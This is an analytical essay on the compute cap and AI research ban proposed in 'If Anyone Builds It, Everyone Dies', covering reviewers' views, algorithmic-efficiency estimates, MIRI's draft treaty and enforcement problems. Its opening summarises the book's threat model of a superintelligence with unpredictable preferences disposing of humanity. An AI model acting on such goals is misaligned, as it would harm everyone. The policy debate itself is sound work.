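# The compute cap proposed in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies": how LessWrong and effective altruist reviewers judged its feasibility and necessity

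## What the book proposes and who reviewed it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligence, an AI that would be better than humans at essentially every mental task. Little, Brown and Company published it in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the race to build such an AI. To achieve this, they propose a compute cap in the form of a very low limit on how many AI chips anyone may hold without monitoring, and a ban on research that makes AI more efficient or more powerful.

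Yudkowsky has worked on the subject since 2000. Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025) that he founded the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that year, intending to build a superintelligence himself, but soon came to think the project dangerous. Soares joined in 2014, became executive director the next year and is now MIRI's president. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) recalls an April 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, that announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy because humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem (the problem of getting an AI to want what humans want). In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to governments and voters instead.

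The book argues that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding. Engineers grow a modern AI through training instead of writing it line by line, and the book argues that the result has preferences that nobody chose and nobody can predict. A superintelligence with such preferences would have no use for people and would have the power to do without them. Nobody could learn from a failed first attempt, because nobody would survive it.

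### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large collection of numbers. To train one, engineers run text and other data through it, measure how far its output differs from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this an enormous number of times. Each repetition consists of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a FLOP. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of FLOP.

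AI chips, or GPUs, are processors that carry out vast numbers of these operations in parallel. The usual reference chip for 2024 is Nvidia's H100. It cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a chapter of the book's online supplement, and it draws about as much power as an average American home. It belongs in a data centre because of its cooling and power needs. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the price at $40,000 and points out that any phone or laptop that cost less does not contain one.

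By the figures in *Article II* of a draft treaty in the supplement, sixteen H100s together perform 15,840 trillion operations a second, or 990 trillion each. At that rate, eight H100s running for a year would perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares write that training a leading AI in 2025 takes more than 100,000 chips working for months. A hundred thousand H100s running for a hundred days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 3,400 times as much as the eight would in a year. Both totals are upper limits, because real chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Collier's figure for a leading training run is lower, in the tens of thousands of chips, but still far more than eight.

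The number of chips does not by itself determine how capable the resulting AI will be, because researchers keep finding methods that need less computing for the same result. A "mixture of experts" model, one of the book's examples, uses only some of its parameters on each word, so it needs fewer operations. Because of such progress, a fixed number of chips can produce a more capable AI each year, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares pair their cap with a research ban.

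### The terms of the proposal

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* reproduces most of the important passages from the book's short policy chapters. The first proposed step is to gather all the computing power that could train or run more powerful new AIs into places where observers from several treaty powers can make sure that nobody uses it to do so. The proposal covers running AIs as well as training them because a finished model can itself do AI research, and running a model takes far less hardware than training it.

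In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares would let existing chips keep running current AI systems such as ChatGPT under inspection, though they acknowledge that confirming the chips were doing nothing else would be a challenge. They also sketch a halt to the production of new AI chips, which they think would be simple because very few companies can do the work. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds one of the key machines.

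*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that nobody knows how to calculate how much computing power would be fatal, so to be safe it proposes a strict limit, "say, at the level of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024". Keeping a ninth such chip at home without monitoring by the international authority would be illegal. The limit applies only to chips outside the monitoring system, so a monitored data centre could hold thousands. Because the limit is based on the power of 2024 chips, someone with newer, faster ones would presumably reach it with fewer.

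The authors are not very attached to the number eight. The book qualifies it with "say", the supplement's page on limiting individual ownership of chips also has "(say) eight" H100s, and their own draft treaty sets the limit at sixteen. They do insist on erring on the low side. A limit that is too low hampers a few people with interesting projects, who would need at least $270,000 to buy nine H100s anyway, while one that is too high, in the authors' view, kills everyone. They concede that humanity might survive a looser limit, but see no reason to find out. This reasoning supports a low number but no particular one, and it depends entirely on the book's thesis, so a reader who thinks extinction unlikely will weigh the two errors differently.

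Yudkowsky and Soares also write in the book that it should not be legal for people "to continue publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI techniques", and that humanity probably cannot survive if it stays legal. In *Why a research ban?*, they argue that a single breakthrough can change how much hardware is dangerous. A 2017 paper made it practical to train useful AIs on specialised commercial chips, which led to the current generation of language models. If another discovery made it possible to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, measures to prevent superintelligence would have to become far more intrusive and would fail sooner.

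The sentence in the book covers only publishing, but in the supplement Yudkowsky and Soares also consider making various AI experiments illegal and using export controls so that nobody could share certain results without a licence. They want police and intelligence agencies to pursue underground research networks as seriously as they would pursue someone enriching uranium in a garage. They guess that a ban on publishing new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies, leaving the rest to the authorities. They offer no evidence for the figure, which is best read as confidence that most scientists obey the law.

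The last clause deals with a country that refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that the United States, Britain, China and Russia all take the danger seriously, but another nuclear power starts work on a data centre to push AI further. The allies would first tell that country that the data centre frightens them and ask it not to build. They would then warn that if it builds the data centre anyway, they will destroy it by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrikes, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. Throughout, they would offer to let the country join the treaty with the same rights and inspections as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares cite existing policy on nuclear proliferation as a precedent. Mowshowitz, who expects readers to seize on the airstrikes, says that this is how states ultimately enforce any treaty.

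Yudkowsky and Soares want leaders to signal that they would join an agreement if others did. The two tell officials explicitly that the goal is not for their own country to give up AI research alone and fall behind. The halt would last for decades, but not permanently. In the supplement's question list for *Chapter 13*, they answer "No" to whether a monitoring regime can last forever, and add that humanity will need some other way out. One candidate is to make humans smarter, so that they have a better chance of solving alignment.

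Yudkowsky and Soares describe the measures in the book's supplement as sketches and guesses. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, they write that they are not policymakers and do not know international law well. MIRI followed with a longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025.

### The reviewers

The people who examined this plan most closely were already worried about AI. Many of them write on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, or on the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

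Alexander, a psychiatrist, writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has made grants to AI safety groups. Collier reports that he recommends the book to general readers but is much less certain than its authors of the main premise. In July 2026 he defended Plan A, a milder scheme under which the United States and China would track AI chips and regulate AI together.

Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI. He calls the book the best treatment for non-experts that he has seen and urges everyone to read it. But he is not convinced by its conclusion that a treaty banning frontier AI is the only way to survive.

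Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, gives the harshest of these verdicts. She finds the book less coherent than Yudkowsky's old blog posts and tells newcomers to read those instead. She writes that, to mainstream AI safety organisations, the eight-GPU limit means giving up valuable work for policies that no one can implement and that would wreck the world economy if anyone did.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, posted a short critical review on Twitter. Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered it in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the comments on that reply, MacAskill said the book disappointed him because it was the authors' chance to make their strongest case, and the arguments were worse than he had expected. He also thinks their proposal is very unlikely to happen.

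Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, joined the same discussion. He objects that Yudkowsky and Soares fail to justify the book's central claim, that superintelligence on current trends is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone. He thinks much weaker claims would have been enough to guide decisions. He would still give the book to a lay reader.

All five reviewers think the danger is real. Collier counts herself among those who seriously worry about superintelligence. MacAskill has in mind a range of roughly 1 to 40 percent for the risk of an AI takeover, with his own estimate towards the bottom, and calls the present situation crazy. The reviewers mostly dispute the book's remedy, although some of that dispute stems from disagreement about how sudden and how certain the danger is.

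Alexander gave the best-known account of the split in the opening of his review, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast released as *Book Review* (2025). He says most people in AI safety, including himself, are uncertain and looking for the least bad incremental steps. They think AI will probably be an exciting technology, with some chance, "5 or 15 or 30 percent", that it turns catastrophically against humanity. They also see risks in too much delay. So they want to lay foundations now by keeping the companies honest and transparent, helping the more responsible ones stay in the race, and funding research into what goals AIs have. They would decide what to do next when the truly dangerous systems are closer, because they expect the threat to be easier to understand and the public easier to persuade by then.

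Alexander puts MIRI's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI at around 95 to 99 percent, though he notes that its people are cagey about the number. MIRI thinks that any plausible gains from better companies, better regulation and better scholarship are orders of magnitude too weak to prevent this. It also does not count on a warning clear enough to make waiting safe. It therefore demands an immediate ban on research that makes AI more capable, to last until the prospects look much better.

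The man who drew this contrast is on one side of it, and he ties the choice of remedy to the probability of extinction more closely than logic requires. MIRI's draft agreement opens with the question of how governments should respond if the chance of extinction were "only" 10 percent, which is well inside the incrementalists' range. MacAskill accepts that someone could put the risk at 10 percent and still believe that only a global moratorium would reduce it, but he says he knows nobody who holds that view. The camps disagree at least as much about whether smaller measures would lower the risk, and whether there will be time to act once the danger is plain.

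Mowshowitz, who fits neither camp neatly, writes that the best solution would be for everyone to coordinate so that nobody tries to build superintelligence until humanity is in a much better position, but he declines to call for the ban. He wants governments to start building the ability to negotiate and enforce a treaty now, in case they need one, along with the transparency to tell whether they do. Yudkowsky and Soares make almost the same request of politicians they have not persuaded, asking them to at least make it possible to halt AI development abruptly later.

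## How low the cap would have to be

Yudkowsky and Soares set their cap low because nobody knows where the danger begins. For the same reason, they write in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that preventing superintelligence for decades amounts to stopping AI research and development entirely. The MIRI paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says it would be better to limit AIs by what they can do, but it uses the amount of computing as a proxy because no one can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

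The right limit also falls as methods improve, so how long a given cap stays safe depends on the speed of algorithmic progress.

### What eight chips could train

The upper limit of 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year for eight H100s assumes 16-bit precision, the usual basis for comparing chips, and no idle time. If the chips use a more realistic 40 percent of their capacity for useful work, they perform roughly 10²³ FLOP a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have likely exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take eight H100s about a thousand years at that rate.

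A skilled owner could do somewhat better. Storing each number in 8 bits instead of 16 doubles the speed of an H100, and the MIRI researchers assume 50 percent utilisation in their calculations. At that speed and utilisation, eight chips perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

Suppose that training an AI with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. This figure is only illustrative, since the true one is unknown. If better methods cut the requirement threefold every year, it will be 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years, reaching 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years and 10²³ after about 6.3. At 10²³ FLOP, someone with eight unmonitored chips could train the dangerous AI in a year without exceeding the book's limit.

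### How fast the requirement falls

Several estimates put the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) derives that figure from the falling price of running AI models, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold annual improvement.

Anson Ho estimates a higher rate in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Epoch AI published in February 2026. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Ho tries to include post-training, which most earlier estimates leave out. This is the further training that can turn a raw language model into one that reasons before it answers.

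Ho is not very confident in the number. Companies often keep their training compute secret, which leaves few models to compare. They may also tune models to do well on benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is. One of Ho's papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make the result badly wrong, and that true growth was perhaps nine times slower.

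Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, studied "catch-up" progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that somebody has already achieved. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, he expects that compute to fall about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. The 60× in the title comes from one way of averaging the data, while the median was 16×.

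The table applies these rates to the same example.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Ho's range, Epoch AI | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| 3× | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess, Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 20× | Scher's expectation, MIRI | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 50× | High end of Ho's range, Epoch AI | 1.2 | 1.8 |

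The eight-chip cap would last a little over six years at the threefold rate but three years at Ho's best guess, and Ho's range gives anywhere from under two years to ten. An error about the danger line has only a modest effect. If the ability requires 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap lasts one more year at the tenfold rate and 2.1 more at the threefold rate.

All these rates come from a period when companies kept training larger models. A cap would end that, and there are two reasons to think methods would then improve more slowly.

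One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, called its teacher. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Under a cap, nobody could legally train stronger teachers, but the existing ones would remain.

The other reason is that some improvements help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes 88 percent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes of this kind, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data.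 Much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have come from using these two changes with more compute.

For training runs of 10²³ FLOP, these results imply progress of about 2.23-fold a year, at which rate the cap would last 8.6 years. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so this estimate extrapolates across a factor of 100,000. It also leaves out gains from better data. The estimate is a reason to hope that a cap would last longer than Ho's best guess implies, but it is a weak basis for setting one.

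### Why a fixed cap expires

A fixed cap will therefore eventually stop working unless governments keep lowering it or research stops. Lowering it would soon become awkward, because keeping the margin that eight H100s give today would mean a limit below a single H100 in 1.9 years at the threefold rate, or in eleven months at the tenfold rate. Choosing between the book's eight chips and the sixteen in MIRI's draft makes little difference by comparison, since halving the cap keeps it effective for less than eight more months at the threefold rate and less than four at the tenfold rate.

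A cap below one H100 would start to affect hardware that people have at home. The book's supplement describes AI chips as tens to thousands of times better at AI work than ordinary computers, but it is comparing them with standard processors. Readers on LessWrong objected that it should have compared them with gaming cards. A contributor to the supplement replied that the best consumer GPUs are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. The contributor thought the world could tolerate a ban on top consumer GPUs, but that a ban on laptops would be very costly or impossible.

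The MIRI researchers expect the same problem. They write that with progress at threefold a year, widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their colleague Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects governance based on computing power to become infeasible if a single consumer GPU can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can erase knowledge of a published method.

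The proposal therefore depends on the research ban at least as much as on the cap. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt that lasts for decades, and no cap can provide that while methods improve at close to the present rate. If methods became three times as efficient every year for twenty years, a training run that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3 × 10¹⁶, which one H100 could perform in little more than a minute. The trend would surely break before then, but the example shows how little the starting number matters over decades. If a ban slowed progress from tenfold a year to tenfold a decade, the eight-chip cap in the worked example would last thirty years instead of three.

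The ban would also have to prevent sudden jumps in efficiency. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give the authorities time to lower the thresholds, but a jump like that might come with little warning.

Before the book came out, a critic on LessWrong used the falling threshold to argue that a treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would fail. The critic said that everyone knows what a nuclear weapon is and no one builds a working one by accident, whereas nobody knows where the line is for AI or whether there is a clear one. As chips and algorithms keep improving, the critic argued, a handful of engineers with consumer hardware will eventually be able to build a dangerous AI. The critic concluded that "when this is your threat vector, it cannot be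 controlled", short of freezing nearly everything in computing.

One commenter accepted that time would still be limited during a pause, but did not think this ruled out a treaty. The commenter argued that lawmakers can choose an arbitrary threshold without knowing the correct one, and that the treaty only has to provide more time, which people must then use quickly.

The commenter is right on the legal point. The MIRI researchers cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Such a limit can be useful without marking any natural boundary. But an arbitrary limit on computing gains only perhaps two to ten years, on Ho's range, if research continues. That could be useful to someone who expects to use the time well. It falls well short of what the book asks for, so the critic's objection still applies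 to any version of the plan without an effective research ban.

### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

The book gives one number, for chips. The MIRI researchers limit both the size of training runs and the number of chips outside monitoring:

- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and obtain written permission from American and Chinese inspectors.
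- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is illegal.
- Any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility.

The chip limit complements the limits on training compute. The researchers calculate that an undeclared cluster of sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for monitoring, in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the outright ban. They consider training at the permitted scale harmless with current methods, but say that their numbers are guesses and that the chip limit might have to fall to eight. They did not start lower partly because smaller clusters are harder to find.

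The ban would cover training runs of a size that is already common. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the limit. The researchers count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. People could keep using these models, but a separate limit on further training would stop anyone from improving them much. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists other treaty proposals with similar thresholds, including two that would reserve training above 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP for a joint international laboratory.

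Because thresholds go out of date, the draft treaty includes a way to change them. The head of its technical body can change the FLOP limits or the permitted cluster size immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. The cap could therefore fall as algorithms improve, as long as both governments agreed.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the researchers expect the limit to affect very few hobbyists. It will affect more of them as hardware gets cheaper. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the price of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 percent a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about $84,000 after five years.

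A cap of sixteen chips, or even eight, would not stop someone from running a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett puts the size of the leading open models at around one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so they could hold such a model, and compression might fit it onto eight. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. The cap therefore has to be in place early enough to prevent such a model from being trained.

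### Plan A's rising ceiling

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a scheme it calls Plan A. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, chip factories, their customers and the data centres that host the chips all register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train AIs publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs. Every company works under the same ceiling on computing, which the participating governments raise gradually, but there is no equivalent of the eight-chip rule. The aim is for ten to fifteen companies in several countries to have about equally good AIs, so that nobody gets far ahead.

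Plan A also reverses the book's ban on publishing research. It would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so any company with the same amount of computing power could build a comparable AI. It would still ban the training of new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after 2030. The planners try to slow algorithmic progress by steering companies towards larger training runs as the main source of improvement, but mandatory publication would still give every covert project the best available methods.

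| Regime | What it limits | What it leaves free | Response to better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | More than eight top 2024 GPUs outside monitoring; AI research and its publication | Smaller holdings; existing AIs on inspected chips | A ban on the research |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; unmonitored clusters above sixteen H100s; research towards superintelligence | Training below 10²² FLOP; existing AIs; approved narrow uses | A research ban and adjustable thresholds |
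| Plan A, AI Futures Project | Unregistered AI chips; training above the shared ceiling; new open-weight models after 2030 | Phones and laptops; AI development up to the ceiling | Slower algorithmic progress, with publication of methods |

Plan A can tolerate a looser limit because a covert project with few chips would still be behind the companies that obey the rules. Under a complete halt, anyone who secretly trained a much stronger AI would have no rivals. The lawful companies' lead is reassuring only if their AIs are safe, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny. Collier thinks the need for such a low cap depends on Yudkowsky and Soares's expectation of a sudden jump to superintelligence.

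The main worry about leaving consumer devices unregulated is that someone might link enough of them together to train a frontier model. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that this would take about 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world today. Slow connections and small memories make ordinary devices much less useful for training than their raw speed suggests. The largest successful decentralised training run so far reached about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips in different places. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government enlisting 5 percent of the world's computers, and does not think it could do so secretly.

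Plan A has a fallback if consumer hardware output looks set to reach about twice its current level. Governments could introduce a cap-and-trade system for consumer chips, have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or combine the two by limiting only the old design. Alexander expects output to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, though an AI-driven economic boom could make this happen sooner.

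Better algorithms could use up this margin much sooner than better hardware could. Halving the computing needed for a given model has the same effect as doubling the number of devices. Ho's best guess implies that this halving takes less than four months, and even if efficiency improves only threefold a year, it takes less than eight. Plan A's efforts to slow algorithmic progress would lengthen these times, and a model at today's frontier might pose little threat by the 2030s, when lawful AIs would be far stronger. Still, a trigger based only on hardware output could take effect too late.

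A new kind of AI that needed very little computing would be a greater problem for all three regimes. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant asked about a covert project that rushed to develop a brain-like design. Someone replied that sudden design improvements that need far less computing than frontier AI have been rare, and that nobody had explained why Plan A would make them more likely. That record suggests such an improvement is unlikely in any single year, but the chance of one grows over the decade that Plan A is meant to last, and still more over the book's several decades.

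The strictest proposal has no threshold. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, posted on LessWrong in April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger calls for an international commitment to eliminate advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments could buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unaccounted-for chips. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI, since phones and laptops have not improved much recently.

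Eliminating the chips and factories would give other countries more time to respond to a violation than monitoring would. The MIRI researchers would keep existing chips in use, but they acknowledge that a country that broke their treaty might move too quickly for others to stop it. They estimate that rebuilding the infrastructure could take a decade or more if the chips and factories were gone. But any chips the authorities missed would matter more. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that a secret stock of 100,000 GPUs confers little advantage under Plan A but might confer a large one if everyone else had given theirs up. Krueger's scheme also becomes less effective the longer it is delayed, because better algorithms would let someone do more with the remaining hardware.

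## Whether the cap and the research ban could be enforced

A compute cap at any level works only if governments can find the chips and tell what they are being used for. The research ban is harder to enforce because a better training method is an idea, which satellites cannot detect. The people who examined enforcement were more hopeful about the cap than about the ban.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

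Scott Alexander wrote in his review that the plan was "more-or-less lifted from the playbook for dealing with nuclear weapons". The main part of that playbook is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. It let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them, while the others promised not to build any in return for help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian plants, a group of supplier states restricts exports, and the great powers pressure any country that seems to want a bomb.

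DAL, the LessWrong critic who used the falling threshold against the plan, compares an AI treaty with the NPT at length in *On Treaties, Nuclear Weapons, and AI*. DAL gives the NPT some credit, because President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975, and there are still only nine. But an AI treaty would have to do far better, because even one country with a superintelligence would be too many.

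DAL also thinks the NPT's task was easier than that of the book's plan. The treaty worked like a cartel, in which the great powers kept their weapons and shared an interest in keeping others out. The one article under which they were to work towards disarmament has achieved little. The book's plan would require the United States and China to give up a technology in which they lead the world.

The money to be made from AI makes enforcement harder. A nuclear weapon is useful only as a weapon, so hardly anyone except governments has tried to build one, but an AI that could do most human work would make its owners very rich. DAL compares it to drugs, which smugglers get even into prisons. Inspectors would have to worry about any group with a few hundred good engineers and a data centre, instead of perhaps two dozen states.

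DAL then argues that a country gains the most from cheating when the limit is zero. If two countries agree on 1,000 warheads each and one secretly builds 1,800, the balance between them barely changes. If they agree on none and one secretly builds 800, it can dominate the other. DAL thinks this is why American and Russian arms treaties have always set fairly high limits.

The commenter who said that a treaty need only buy time accepts that this last point is a real difficulty but disputes the others. The commenter argues that even a great power that wanted to cheat would want everyone else to obey, which is about as much common interest as the nuclear powers had. Anyone who built an illegal AI would also have to use it in secret, which would make it much harder to profit from. The commenter agrees that this treaty would be harder to enforce than the nuclear ones, but thinks the obstacles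 could be overcome for a while, and adds that governments have not tried as hard at non-proliferation as they have at some other things.

The point about secrecy is a good answer for companies, since a company can hardly sell a product it must deny having. It has less force against a state that wants an advantage over its rivals, as the commenter admits. Two participants in a 2026 LessWrong discussion of Plan A disagreed about whether countries would cheat. One thought that if the United States and China were frightened enough to sign such a treaty, neither would want to. The other answered that fear determines how low the two countries set the limit, and that each would still gain by slightly exceeding it.

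Whether a treaty would hold depends largely on what the leaders believe. A government that fully accepted the book's thesis would regard building a superintelligence in secret as suicide, so the 800 warheads would be a poor analogy. But a government could accept most of the thesis and still trust its own scientists to stop just short of the danger. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so a treaty could plausibly fail this way.

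### Hidden data centres

Inspectors can visit a nuclear reactor without learning many military secrets, but DAL doubts that this is possible with data centres. DAL gives the example of Chinese inspectors visiting the US National Security Agency's centre in Utah. American officials could hardly reassure them by saying that the computers were used to spy on China's armed forces rather than to train AI. Access to declared sites would not be enough either, because a government could put a data centre in a bunker on a military base. Inspections in Iraq show how difficult it is to decide how much access to demand. In the 1980s IAEA inspectors were too deferential and missed a nuclear programme. In the 1990s inspectors demanded so much access that Saddam Hussein refused, although he no longer had an active programme.

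Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which is in their online supplement. Within 120 days, every member country would move all clusters above the sixteen-chip limit into declared facilities and register them, with serial numbers where possible. Each country would update its register every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips two weeks ahead. Inspectors would watch the facilities through tamper-proof cameras and measure their power use, heat and network traffic. They could also rerun a sample of the declared work elsewhere to check that the operator had described it honestly. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

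Countries would also try to keep AI chips apart from other computers. This could ease the Utah problem, because an intelligence agency could move its AI chips to a separate building and keep inspectors away from the rest of its machines. It would still have to let foreigners examine the chips it used for intelligence work. The draft allows for less intrusive inspection methods at sensitive sites, but does not specify them.

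For undeclared sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections. A majority of a fifteen-member council could order one, no country could veto it, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A day is too short to empty a large data centre unnoticed, but long enough to erase much of the data on the machines. The host would also have to approve the inspectors, so an uncooperative government could stall.

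*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, predicts that governments will distrust each other's declarations, with China and the United States each assuming that the other is hiding chips. It proposes that intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. The paper stresses that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, so it does not help much if new, monitored chips soon outnumber the old ones.

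Larger clusters are easier to find. If an H100 draws about as much power as an American home, a cluster of 100,000 needs as much electricity as a fair-sized city, while a cluster of sixteen needs no more than a short street. DAL's critic says that uranium centrifuges are easier to hide than Stargate, OpenAI's giant data-centre project, but harder to hide than a single rack of servers. Governments could therefore probably find a cluster on the scale of those used for today's leading training runs, but their chances of finding dangerous clusters will get worse as AI methods improve and smaller clusters become dangerous.

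One commenter on Astral Codex Ten predicted that the United States and China would both build hidden clusters if a treaty restricted large ones. Another replied that each country's spies would be looking for the other's, and that a working cluster, unlike a stored warhead, needs a constant supply of power.

The most troubling precedent comes from a later LessWrong post arguing that international law cannot prevent extinction. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a germ-weapons programme, Biopreparat, from 1975 until the early 1990s. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and Western intelligence failed to detect it for most of that time. The convention had no inspectors, and a large AI project would be harder to conceal than a germ laboratory because it would need as much electricity as a city. But the case shows that a determined state can keep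 a great many people quiet.

The MIRI researchers acknowledge the risk. They think large secret state facilities probably do not exist yet, but may appear if governments come to see superintelligence as strategically valuable. They find it hard to predict how well verification would work. World leaders might one day have to choose between the danger of someone else's covert project and the danger of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

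### The cost to liberty

Zvi Mowshowitz rejects many people's first objection to such monitoring, that it would require a police state. He thinks governments could monitor whatever hardware they chose if they all wanted to, and that the book's regime would restrict people's practical freedoms less than Britain's Online Safety Act does. Under that act, he writes, people must show identification to change the settings on a home Nvidia GPU or to use Wikipedia.

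A LessWrong commenter noted that Mowshowitz gave no source for this claim. The commenter had asked ChatGPT, which answered that the law does not require what he described, though it found partial truths and worrying ambiguities. A chatbot's reading of a statute is weak evidence, but it was up to Mowshowitz to support his claim, and his comparison is weak without evidence. The comparison also fits only half of the plan, since a limit on chips would rarely affect private individuals, while a ban on publishing research restricts what people may say.

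Alexander made a more careful argument in July 2026 on Astral Codex Ten, where he defended Plan A, which is looser than the book's cap. He compared its chip rules to the American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these drugs and the pharmacies that buy them register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the system extremely annoying because it brings more forms, arguments with pharmacists and occasional crippling shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, he says, and nobody outside the trade feels surveilled. He argues that AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them and those factories belong to bigger companies.

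Alexander estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of annoyance among American industries, and raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent. The percentiles roughly summarize three guesses: 40th to 75th from Alexander himself, 20th to 95th from a chip expert he consulted, and 60th to 97th from the AI model Claude Fable. By all three guesses, the rules would be strict but within the range that other industries already face.

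He admits that Plan A has drawbacks, chiefly its ban on new open-weight models. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it, such as the requirement to publish algorithms.

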